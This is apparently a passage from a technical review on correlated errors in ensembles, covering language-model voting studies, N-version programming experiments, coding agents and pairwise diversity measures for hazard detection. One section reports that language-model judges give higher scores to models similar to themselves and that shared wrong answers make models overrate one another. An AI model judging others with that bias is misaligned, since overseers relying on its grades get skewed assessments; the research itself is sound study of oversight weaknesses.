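To control for accuracy, Kim replaced every quantity with its rank, used linear regression to remove the part that the accuracy ranks could predict, and correlated what remained. Controlling only for the best member's accuracy isn't enough, because among ensembles with equally good best members, disagreement still rises as the others get weaker. Controlling for mean accuracy as well fixes the members' total number of errors. By the identity from the second section, disagreement can then rise only if the members share fewer errors, and its correlation with the voting gain becomes positive.

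When mean accuracy is fixed, disagreement falls linearly as the double-fault rate rises, so the 0.29 for disagreement and the −0.43 for the double-fault rate are not separate findings. They differ in size only because Kim worked with ranks. Both reflect the unsurprising fact that shared errors hurt a majority vote.

### How stable the controlled result is

Accuracy accounts for 92% of the variation in disagreement, so the controlled correlation depends on the remaining 8%, and small changes in the method could change it a lot. Kim warns that the positive value for disagreement depends on the linear control and on which models are in the pool. The fifth measure in the audit, the share of inputs that at least one of two models gets wrong, behaved similarly. Its correlation was −0.65 without controls and 0.34 with them, but it fell to 0.09 when Kim replaced the linear control with a more flexible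 one. In a smaller pool of 16 models, it was about 0.

The double-fault rate predicted the voting gain more consistently. Its correlation with the gain stayed negative under all six linear controls that Kim tried, ranging from −0.34 to −0.82, and was −0.51 when Kim compared only ensembles with closely matched accuracies. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the correlation was −0.55. But among 84 ensembles drawn from nine models of Chinese origin, it was only −0.04.

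The correlation was also much weaker on hard questions. Kim used 15 of the models to sort the questions by difficulty and formed ensembles from the other 15. In two random divisions of the models, the correlation was −0.85 and −0.75 on easy questions, but −0.22 and −0.18 on hard ones. Most of the questions that Kim had excluded for unreadable answers were hard, the kind on which the double-fault rate is least informative.

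Kim also tried replacing the double-fault rate with the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. A concurrent study of 67 models examines the same rate. In Kim's test, the all-wrong rate's controlled correlation with the voting gain was only −0.10. This fits the three-member formula in the previous section, which shows that a vote can benefit when joint errors are concentrated on questions that every member gets wrong. A high voting gain is therefore weak evidence of a low all-wrong rate.

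Despite the correlation of −0.43, the double-fault rate did not predict well which ensembles would gain from voting. Kim calculated double-fault rates on half the questions and used them to predict which ensembles of three would gain on the other half. Given one ensemble that gained and one that did not, the double-fault rate would identify the one that gained about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This test did not control for accuracy, so it reflects how the raw score would perform in practice.

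All 31,900 ensembles reuse the same 30 models, so they are far from independent. Kim therefore reported no significance tests and recalculated the main correlation on random subsets of the models. For ensembles of three, 95% of the results fell between −0.54 and −0.19. For ensembles of four, the range was −0.52 to 0.05, which includes zero, so even the direction of the correlation is less certain.

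### Fifteen models on Colombian law

A larger ensemble can fail in the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

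This vote was a success by Theisen and colleagues' standard. The 15 models were right 74.6% of the time on average, so voting removed more than a third of the average model's errors. But four of the models were more accurate than the vote, and a user who knew which they were would have done better using any of them.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the result to correlated errors. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement would arise by chance, since there are only three wrong options. But it probably hurt the vote, because scattered wrong answers are easier to outvote. Unequal accuracy probably contributed too, since a model that was right on 58% of the questions had the same weight as one that was right on 90%.

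They also conclude that no rule for combining the answers could recover the correct ones without supervision. But they tested only a vote in which every model counts equally, which isn't enough to show this. A rule that gave more weight to the stronger models might have done better.

### A proposed law of ensemble gain

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, makes the most direct case for the opposite view, that a properly adjusted diversity score can predict the gain. The study pairs a stronger language model with a weaker one. Each model answers every question 24 times, and the final answer is the most common one in the weighted pool. In the main experiments, the stronger model has 60% of the weight.

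If each model answered only once, the stronger model's answer would always be chosen. With repeated answers, the weaker model can change the result when the stronger model's answers are split. Suppose the stronger model gives a wrong answer 13 times and the correct one 11 times, while the weaker model gives the correct answer 20 times. The correct answer then wins the pooled vote. If the stronger model had given the wrong answer all 24 times, the weaker model could not have outvoted it.

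Ali starts from the two cells of the two-by-two table in which exactly one model is right. "Rescue" questions are those that only the weaker model gets right on its own, and "damage" questions are those that only the stronger one gets right. The damage share always exceeds the rescue share by exactly the gap in accuracy between the two models. Apart from rare cases in which pooling changes the result on other questions,

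gain = α · rescue share − γ · damage share,

where α is the fraction of rescue questions that the pooled vote gets right and γ is the fraction of damage questions that it gets wrong. For 45 pairs formed from ten open-weight models and tested on 3,000 science and other graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, α averaged 0.338 and γ averaged 0.165. Substituting these values gives a forecast:

predicted gain = 0.173 · rescue share − 0.165 · accuracy gap.

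Adding the weaker model therefore helps roughly when its rescue share is larger than the accuracy gap. Suppose the stronger model is right on 85% of questions. A partner that is right on 83%, with a rescue share of 5%, should raise accuracy by about half a percentage point. A partner that is right on 75%, with a rescue share of 4.5%, should lower it by about 0.9 points, although the two rescue shares are almost the same.

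This agrees with Kim's result more than the word "law" might suggest. Disagreement is the rescue share plus the damage share, so the rescue share is half the difference between disagreement and the accuracy gap. In terms of disagreement, the forecast is about 0.087 · disagreement − 0.25 · accuracy gap, so it rises with disagreement when the gap is fixed and falls as the gap grows.

Ali also proposed an adjusted error correlation, which divides the ordinary one by the highest value possible given the two classifiers' accuracies. In an earlier example, a weak classifier repeated nine of a strong one's ten errors and made 101 others, but their error correlation was only 0.25. The adjusted value is 0.89, which makes it much clearer that the weak classifier can correct almost none of the strong one's errors.

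The table shows how well each quantity ranked the 45 pairs by their actual gain. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. In the forensic tasks, models answered 98 questions by using software tools to investigate disk images and network traffic.

| | SuperGPQA | GPQA Diamond | Forensic tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that gained | 20 of 45 | 11 of 45 | 7 of 45 |
| Rank correlation with gain: predicted gain | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
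| Rescue share | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy gap | −0.77 | −0.42 | −0.80 |
| Adjusted error correlation | −0.85 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Error correlation | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The unadjusted error correlation barely predicted the gain from voting on the two question sets, and on the forensic tasks the relationship had the wrong sign. These results are a reason for caution about treating it as a sign of useful diversity. For example, *The ORCA Benchmark* (Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues, 2025) describes five chatbots as partly complementary because their results on calculation tasks had correlations of about 0.40 to 0.65.

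The forecast succeeded on the forensic tasks even though Ali fitted α and γ only to SuperGPQA, which is very different. On GPQA Diamond, its errors were slightly larger than those from predicting no gain for every pair, so it was useful there only for ranking pairs. All three tests used the same ten models, so it is unclear whether the fitted values would suit other models.

The forecast requires the correct answers, since the rescue share is calculated from which questions each model got right. With those and two answers per question from each model, the pooled vote can be tested directly. On SuperGPQA, that test ranked the pairs better than the forecast did, with a correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.73. The forecast is most useful when each model gives only one answer per question, because the 60:40 vote then always follows the stronger model and there is no gain to measure.

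Other 2026 work suggests that diversity can help if engineers change the models. Kim cites D-FUSEr, a method that improves the majority vote by changing how a language model's errors are distributed. This result and the weak correlations in Kim's audit can both be true, because the audit only compared models as they were.

Even in Ali's experiments, the largest gains came from weak pairs. On SuperGPQA, the largest gain from a 60:40 vote was 2.7 points, for two models that were right on about 47% of the questions. The best single model was right on 69%, and combining it with the second-best model at equal weights raised accuracy to 70.8%. On GPQA Diamond, adding the second-best model to the best one reduced accuracy at every weight Ali tried.

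## Why do separately built classifiers fail on the same inputs?

Two classifiers can fail on the same inputs even if their developers never exchanged code, data or ideas. The simplest explanation is that some inputs are hard for almost any classifier.

Software engineers worked out the consequences in the 1980s while studying N-version programming, in which N teams separately write a program to the same specification and the programs, called versions, vote on each output. This was expected to be very reliable, provided that the versions failed independently.

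### The difficulty model

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that developing versions independently does not make them fail independently. Their model covers all the versions that programmers might write to a given specification. The difficulty of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the share of these versions that fail on it.

Suppose an engineer draws two versions at random from the population and runs both on the same randomly chosen input.

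1. On a particular input *x*, each version fails with probability θ(*x*). The engineer drew them independently, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. Averaging over all inputs, weighted by how often they occur in use, gives the overall rates. The mean error rate *e* is the average of θ(*x*), and the joint error rate is the average of θ(*x*)².
3. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. Therefore

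joint error rate = *e*² + variance of difficulty.

If errors were independent, two versions would fail together with probability *e*². Variance in difficulty across inputs adds to this probability. The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult. Otherwise, separately built versions fail together more often, on average over pairs, than independence predicts, though a particular pair may share fewer errors.

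The derivation applies to classifiers as well as programs. For classifiers, the population is every classifier that a given building method could produce, so an input's difficulty depends on the method as well as the input itself. If every developer uses training data with the same wrong labels, inputs that resemble the mislabeled examples will be difficult for the whole population, even if a person would find them easy.

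The variance reaches its maximum, *e*(1 − *e*), when either all versions or none fail on each input. Dividing the actual variance by this maximum gives the error correlation for a typical pair of versions. The correlation is 0 when all inputs are equally difficult and 1 when all versions fail on the same inputs.

### An example with easy and hard inputs

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard. Each classifier errs with probability 0.01 on an easy input and 0.5 on a hard one, and the errors of two classifiers are independent within each group.

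| Inputs | Share of inputs | One classifier errs | Both err | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 0.01% | 0 |
| Hard | 10% | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| All | 100% | 5.9% | 2.5% | 0.90 |

If errors were independent over all inputs, both classifiers would be wrong on 0.059², or 0.35%, of them. The actual rate is seven times as high, because the variance of difficulty adds 2.16 percentage points.

Q is 0 in each group but 0.90 overall because an input that the first classifier gets wrong is probably hard. About 85% of the first classifier's errors fall on hard inputs, where the second classifier errs half the time. The second classifier therefore errs on 43% of the inputs that the first gets wrong, compared with 5.9% of all inputs.

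A high Q therefore does not prove that two classifiers have a common origin. If an engineer could group the test inputs by difficulty and calculate Q within each group, values near 0 in every group would suggest that difficulty explains the overlap in errors. The overall Q also depends on the proportion of hard inputs in the test set.

Voting helps very little in this example. A majority vote of three classifiers is wrong on 5.0% of inputs, compared with 1.0% if their errors were independent. Adding more classifiers can't reduce the error below 5%, because on the hard inputs the vote is no better than a coin toss.

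If the error probability on hard inputs were 0.6 instead of 0.5, adding members could increase the error rate. A single classifier would err on 6.9% of all inputs, a vote of three on 6.5%, a vote of five on 6.8% and a vote of seven on 7.1%. Eckhardt and Lee had asked whether there might be a best number of versions, and in this example it is three. They also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe shared failures, because the chance of a shared failure probably varies from input to input.

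### Finding the difficult inputs

An input's difficulty is the share of versions that fail on it, so estimating it directly requires many versions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, suggested a shortcut for classifiers with two labels, which often produce a score between 0 and 1. They took a score near 0 or 1 as a sign of an easy input and a score in the middle as a sign of a difficult one.

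They used this idea to detect malicious network traffic. A first neural network handled the inputs it was confident about and passed the rest to a second network, which was trained only on inputs that were difficult for the first. They report that this ensemble did significantly better than a single network.

However, some inputs mislead classifiers without lowering their confidence, so a confidence score cannot reveal that these inputs are difficult. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. Models from both developers gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. All four models were wrong on six questions. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, and the paper lists flawed questions as a possible cause of these errors, alongside shared misconceptions and biases from training.

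### When different methods find different inputs hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both versions from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions built by different methods. Method A gives each input a difficulty θA(*x*) and method B gives it a difficulty θB(*x*), so one version of each kind both fail on the input with probability θA(*x*) · θB(*x*). Averaging over inputs gives

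joint error rate = *e*A · *e*B + covariance of the two difficulties.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, and joint errors are then rarer than they would be if the errors were independent.

In the example above, suppose that each method still finds 10% of inputs hard. The joint error rate then depends on how many of these hard inputs are the same for both:

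| Hard inputs that both methods share | Joint error rate |
|---|---|
| All | 2.51% |
| Half | 1.31% |
| A tenth | 0.35% |
| None | 0.11% |

If the methods share a tenth of their hard inputs, as they would by chance, joint errors are as common as they would be if errors were independent. If they share none, joint errors fall to less than a third of that rate, and Q is −0.56. If they share half, joint errors are still almost four times as common as under independence.

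*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes the covariance as unlikely to be negative in practice, and Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case. Their result is the worst case because θA · θB can never exceed the average of θA² and θB². An A version and a B version therefore fail together no more often than the average for two A versions and two B versions, but they can still fail together more often than two versions built by the better method.

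Using different sensors is an obvious way to make classifiers find different inputs hard. Bloomfield and colleagues' experimental golf cart measured distance with a stereo camera and with lidar, which uses laser pulses. Darkness impairs a camera but not usually lidar. Even so, in laboratory tests the lidar failed to detect an obstacle in the camera's blind spot, or located it inaccurately.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

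The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Before entering the experiment, each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that a common test would not filter out common faults.

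They then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But several versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight of the 27 failed. Jack Ganssle, who writes about embedded software, quotes their conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level" for this problem.

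In a questionnaire about which parts of the problem had caused the most trouble, the students gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits the difficulty model.

These versions were conventional programs, not trained classifiers. A version was counted as failing if any of its 241 outputs was wrong, although only one output was the launch decision, so the counts don't show how often several versions made the same wrong decision.

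Extra versions can still reduce failures even when they don't fail independently. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson say they tested one aspect of N-version programming, the statistical independence of failures. Using data from Knight and Leveson and from a large programming competition, Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that diverse versions reduce the probability of failure by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. This gain is large, but usually much smaller than independence would give.

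### A repeat with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They gave the original specification to five such systems, running 23 language models between them, and asked for a program in each of three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But at least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

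Changing the programming language did little to stop programs from failing on the same inputs. In each language, 419 inputs caused two or more programs to fail. There were only 429 such inputs overall, so at least 399 of them must have caused two or more programs to fail in every language. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If two programs each failed independently on 419 inputs in a million, they would usually have no failures in common.

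Most of the shared failures involved one geometric mistake. The specification requires the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is larger than necessary when the points form an obtuse triangle. Inputs that expose this mistake are "difficult" in Eckhardt and Lee's sense because many coding agents make it, even though the correct calculation is not especially hard. Ambiguity in the specification caused some of the other failures.

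Ron and colleagues also tested every possible majority vote of three programs. A vote failed on an average of 131 inputs, compared with 387 for a single program, and they regard this as strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one program caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total, while the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting one bad program. Voting cannot remove a mistake that most of the voters share, and the worst votes still failed on 419 inputs.

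*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across a wider range of tasks. Twelve language models wrote programs for 224 contest-style programming problems. The researchers analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately, because mixing easy and hard tests can make failures coincide even if nothing else connects the programs.

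Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but still far more than they would have if they had failed independently. A vote of five programs raised the average share of problems solved without any failed test from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

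### Developer, accuracy and shared wrong answers

Some inputs are also much harder than others for language models answering multiple-choice questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that all 37 models it tested were wrong on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. If the questions had been equally difficult and the errors independent, even models that were each wrong 80% of the time would all have missed only about three. On one question, all 37 models chose the same one of nine wrong answers.

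In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied what makes models' wrong answers match. They used two public collections of results, Hugging Face's with 349 models and Helm with 71. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. The average was 60% on Helm, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42% on Hugging Face, where it would give 13%.

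The rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong doesn't show how often both are wrong. Two models can almost always give the same answer in those cases and still have a low double-fault rate, if such cases are rare. The measure matters most for systems that act whenever their members agree.

Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair increases the rate of matching wrong answers. The table shows these estimates in percentage points.

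| Characteristic of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | Not included |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 | 13.5 |

Using models from different companies helps, but on Helm the effect is small compared with that of accuracy. Models from different companies can also be less independent than they appear. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

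One possible reason that more accurate models share more errors is that developers are converging on similar data and training methods. Accurate models may also have few errors left except on questions with an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. A mistake in the key would cause the same correct answer from several good models to be counted as a shared error.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found the same trend with a different measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as kappa but uses the probability each model gives to every option. Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option when each samples its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is the same probability for two unrelated models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real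 models do.

The study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models were more similar on both question sets tested.

Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the trend is probably not just due to stronger models' remaining errors being on harder questions. Difficulty could still cause shared errors, because the variation in difficulty that produces them can also be large within a set of hard questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models differ.

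These shared errors make models less reliable as checks on one another. Kim and colleagues graded models by how often they agreed with another model's answers. This overrated models less accurate than the grader, because wrong answers that matched the grader's counted as correct. *Great Models Think Alike* asked nine models to judge free-text answers without the correct solutions, and all nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After controlling for the judged model's accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

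### Can differences in writing predict shared errors?

Measuring joint errors requires correct labels, so it would be useful to predict these errors from ordinary text. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested two ways of doing this with 38 models. They collected about 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, used them to measure how much each pair of models differed, and compared that difference with the pair's shared errors on ten separate question sets.

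The first measure, semantic distance, compares the meanings of responses by turning each one into a list of numbers. The second compares their patterns by using a compression program, which stores repeated patterns in less space. If C(*x*) and C(*y*) are the compressed sizes of two responses and C(*xy*) is their compressed size when joined together, then

compression distance = (C(*xy*) − the smaller of C(*x*) and C(*y*)) / the larger of C(*x*) and C(*y*).

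For example, suppose two responses compress to 400 and 500 bytes. If they take 850 bytes together, the distance is 0.90. If they share many patterns and take only 600 bytes together, it is 0.40.

Responses can also compress well together just because their character frequencies match. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes in each response, recalculated the distance, and removed the part of the original distance that the shuffled version could predict. A larger compression distance went with slightly more shared failure before this adjustment and with less after it.

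They measured shared failure as the share of comparisons with at least one wrong model in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected this share for chance, allowing for wrong options that many models choose. The table shows average rank correlations with the corrected measure. These correlations should be negative if diversity protects against shared failure.

| Measure | Controlling for accuracy | Also controlling for the other measure |
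|---|---|---|
| Semantic distance | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Adjusted compression distance | −0.15 | −0.22 |

Semantic distance barely predicted shared failure. Adjusted compression distance predicted it more consistently, and with both controls its correlation with shared failure was negative on all ten question sets. Average shared failure was 0.086 in the fifth of pairs with the greatest compression distance and 0.167 in the fifth with the smallest. For semantic distance, the corresponding figures were 0.139 and 0.141.

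The second column is harder to interpret because the two measures are correlated at 0.79. Controlling for one removes most of the variation in the other, so the positive value for semantic distance doesn't mean that models with more varied answers are more likely to fail together. The correlations for compression distance are also weak and leave most of the variation between pairs unexplained.

The correction for chance also leaves out an important cause of shared failure: some questions are harder than others. It calculates how often both models should be wrong from their overall error rates alone. Some of the shared failure that remains after the correction may therefore come from variation in difficulty, which would make even unrelated models fail together. Tieman and Markou leave open whether choosing models that are far apart on their measure would make an ensemble more reliable.

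## Can pairwise scores show how often a whole system misses a hazard?

An ensemble's score on a pairwise measure is an average over all the test inputs and, if there are more than two members, over all the pairs. Both averages can hide missed hazards. Hazards are usually a small part of the test data, so errors on them barely affect the score. In a system with three or more members, counting the hazards each pair misses does not show how many all the members miss.

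### How overall scores hide missed hazards

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 test images show a hazard. Two detectors miss the same 8 hazards and catch the other 12. Each also raises 40 false alarms, all on different images. Each detector therefore makes 48 errors, for an accuracy of 95.2%. Their double-fault rate is 0.8%, their disagreement is 0.08 and their Q is 0.64. Even under the any-alarm rule, which needs only one detector to flag a hazard, the system misses 8 of the 20 hazards, or 40%, although none of these scores looks worrying.

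Another pair of detectors could have exactly the same overall scores without letting any hazard through. Each again misses 8 hazards and raises 40 false alarms, but now they miss different hazards and share 8 of their false alarms. They still make 48 errors each and share 8, so the overall two-by-two table doesn't change. Separate tables for hazards and harmless images reveal the difference:

| | Q | Disagreement | Double-fault rate |
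|---|---|---|---|
| **Same hazards missed: all 1,000 images** | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 20 hazards | 1.00 | 0.00 | 40% |
| 980 harmless images | −1.00 | 0.08 | 0% |
| **Different hazards missed: all 1,000 images** | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.8% |
| 20 hazards | −1.00 | 0.80 | 0% |
| 980 harmless images | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.8% |

The scores for each class use the usual formulas, applied to a two-by-two table of only the test inputs whose correct label is that class, with N as the number of those inputs. The overall double-fault rate is the average of the class rates, weighted by class size. For the first pair, that is 0.02 · 40% + 0.98 · 0% = 0.8%.

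Missed hazards can therefore never add more to the overall double-fault rate than the hazards' share of the test set. Two detectors that never raised an alarm would miss all 20 hazards, yet their overall double-fault rate would be only 2% and each would be right on 98% of the images. The double-fault rate within the hazard class can reach 100%, and it doesn't depend on how many harmless images the engineers included.

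The overall Q is not a weighted average of the Q values for each class. In the earlier example of easy and hard inputs, Q was 0 in each group and 0.90 overall. A low overall Q therefore doesn't limit how high Q can be for hazards.

A score described as class-wise may not solve this problem. *VICAL*, which concerns image collections where some classes have far fewer examples than others, calculates a correlation for each class between the probabilities that two members give to that class. It uses all the test images, including those that belong to other classes, and then averages the correlations over the classes. A safety engineer would need the members' results on images that show the hazard, kept separate from all other results.

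Which errors matter also depends on the combination rule. Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of networks that read handwritten digits and gave an answer only when both agreed. They treated a wrong answer as the dangerous failure, so they counted the images on which both networks chose the same wrong digit. Two networks of the same design, with error rates of 1.60% and 1.51% on the 10,000 test images, agreed on a wrong digit for 1.12% of the images. When the first network was paired with one of a different design, which had an error rate of 0.42%, the rate of shared wrong answers fell to 0.19%. That is still 19 images, whereas fewer than one would be expected if the two networks erred independently.

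### Diversity and rare classes

Shuo Wang and Xin Yao studied how diversity affects performance on a rare class in *Theoretical study of the relationship between diversity and single-class measures* (2009) and *Relationships between diversity of classification ensembles and single-class performance measures* (2013). They noted that the rare class usually matters most in problems such as medical diagnosis and fraud detection, so they compared Q with measures of single-class performance as well as overall accuracy.

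Recall is the share of a class that the system finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. The F-measure combines the two into one number. Under the any-alarm rule, the detectors that miss the same 8 hazards have a recall of 60%. They raise 92 alarms, 12 of them correct, so their precision is 13%.

Wang and Yao started from the best and worst voting patterns described by Kuncheva and colleagues, and identified six situations in which diversity affects the single-class measures differently. In experiments on artificial and real data with very uneven classes, they found strong correlations between diversity and performance. More diversity generally helped the rare class. It also helped overall performance on two measures that suit uneven classes better than plain accuracy.

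Wang (2011), in *Ensemble diversity for class imbalance learning*, used these findings to design AdaBoost.NC, a version of AdaBoost that takes diversity into account during training. When the training data included extra copies of the rare examples, AdaBoost.NC recognised the rare class well without reducing overall performance. Wang attributes this to smoother boundaries between classes, which followed the few rare examples less closely.

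These results are more encouraging than most of the classical experiments on overall accuracy. But they describe a general tendency, and diversity can reduce recall when members miss most of the rare class. Suppose three detectors each catch 40% of hazards. If they always catch the same ones, a majority vote also catches 40%. If their errors are independent, the vote catches only 35%, because two detectors seldom catch the same hazard. Under the any-alarm rule, independence would instead raise the share caught from 40% to 78%. Whether diversity helps find hazards therefore depends on the combination rule as well as the members.

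### Same pairwise scores, different all-wrong rates

With three or more detectors, even the complete tables for every pair do not settle how often all the members fail.

Consider three classifiers tested on 1,000 hazards. Each misses 100, and every pair shares 20 of those misses, so Q is 0.44 for every pair. These numbers are compatible with two very different teams:

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
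| Hazards missed by all three | 0 | 20 |
| Missed by exactly two | 60 | 0 |
| Missed by exactly one | 180 | 240 |
| Missed by none | 760 | 740 |
| Missed under the any-alarm rule | 0 (0%) | 20 (2%) |
| Missed under majority vote | 60 (6%) | 20 (2%) |

In Team 1, each pair of members shares 20 missed hazards, and these are different for each pair. In Team 2, all three pairs share the same 20 missed hazards. The all-wrong rate, the share of inputs that every member gets wrong, is therefore 0% for Team 1 and 2% for Team 2. Other teams with 20 shared misses per pair could have any rate in between.

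Team 1 is better under the any-alarm rule and Team 2 is better under majority vote. A majority vote fails once two members are wrong, so a third error makes no difference, while the any-alarm rule fails only when all three are wrong. An engineer who chose Team 2 for its majority vote and then switched to the any-alarm rule would be using the worse team for that rule.

Measures that score the whole ensemble at once can have the same problem. One of these, coincident failure diversity, is 0.88 for Team 1 and 0.92 for Team 2. Team 2 scores as more diverse even though it lets 20 hazards through, because more of its errors are made by one member alone.

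Kuncheva and colleagues also tried a version of Q for three classifiers at once. It was undefined for 13 of their 28 patterns of three equally accurate classifiers because the formula divided by zero, and they found it less useful than they had hoped.

### What the pairwise tables can rule out

The all-wrong rate can't exceed the lowest double-fault rate of any pair, because when every member misses a hazard, both members of every pair miss it. One pair of detectors that seldom miss the same hazard is enough to keep the all-wrong rate low, however similar the other members are. The double-fault rate averaged over all pairs can be high even when such a pair exists.

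Pairwise scores can also set a lower limit on how often all three classifiers are wrong. If the misses one member shares with each of the other two add up to more than its total misses, all three must miss some of the same inputs. For three classifiers that each err on 10% of inputs, with every pair sharing errors on 6%, the all-wrong rate must lie between 2% and 6%. If every pair shares errors on only 2%, the lower limit is 0, as in Team 1.

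*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports results for three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, that judged which of two responses was better. They were right about 92% of the time on average, and their average error correlation was 0.56. The paper also reports that they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. For two judges, a correlation of 0.56 implies a ratio close to that, so the 7.7 figure probably describes pairs of models rather than all three.

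On these figures, a typical pair of judges was wrong together on nearly 5% of the comparisons, so all three were wrong together on somewhere between about 1.5% and 5%. The majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, an error rate of 6.7%. For three members, the vote's error rate and the average double-fault rate together determine the all-wrong rate, which is roughly 4% here. If the errors were independent, it would be 0.05%. The calculation uses rounded averages, but it shows that assuming independence can greatly underestimate how often three accurate judges are all wrong when they share their errors.

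### When a subgroup fails together

Averaging over pairs can also hide a group of members that share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors concentrate in such a group, the measured correlation can fall while the majority decision becomes less reliable.

An example with five classifiers and 1,000 inputs shows how this can happen. At first, all five are wrong together on 50 inputs, and each is also wrong alone on 50 others. The error correlation is 0.44 for every pair, and the majority vote fails on the 50 shared inputs. Then three of the classifiers start to fail together on 50 more inputs, which the other two get right. The vote now fails on 100 inputs.

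The average error correlation still falls from 0.44 to 0.42, and the average Q falls from 0.89 to 0.84. The correlation rises for the three pairs inside the group but falls for the six pairs with one classifier inside and one outside. The all-wrong rate stays at 5%, so the any-alarm rule is unaffected. An engineer who looked only at these averages would see slightly more diversity and miss that the vote's errors had doubled.

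Hossain and colleagues also summarise correlation as an effective number of judges:

effective number = *L* / (1 + (*L* − 1) · average error correlation).

Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.21 count as about 3.5 independent ones. This effective number describes how much random variation remains after averaging the judges' error rates. Hossain and colleagues caution that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In their results, a mixed group of 11 judges had an effective number of 3.8 and the trio above had 1.4, but the trio's vote was more accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5%.

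### The common-shock model

In the June 2026 preprint *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen proves that pairwise results cannot determine the all-wrong rate for three or more members. The proof uses three classifiers that are each wrong half the time, with every pair wrong together on exactly a quarter of inputs. Every pair looks independent, with a Q of 0, but the all-wrong rate can be 0 or 25%. Three fully independent classifiers would have a rate of 12.5%.

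The same holds for more accurate classifiers. If three members each err on 10% of inputs and every pair errs together on exactly 1%, Q is 0 for every pair. The all-wrong rate would be 0.1% if all three erred independently, but it could be as high as 1%.

Anyone who estimates the all-wrong rate from pairwise scores must therefore assume something about how larger groups fail. Chen compares two assumptions. In the common-shock model, a share *s* of inputs defeats every member at once, and on all other inputs each member errs independently with probability *r*. Then

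error rate of each member = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *r*

double-fault rate = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *r*²

all-wrong rate of *L* members = *s* + (1 − *s*) · *r*^*L*.

Adding members shrinks the last term of the third equation but does not change *s*, so the all-wrong rate can never fall below *s*.

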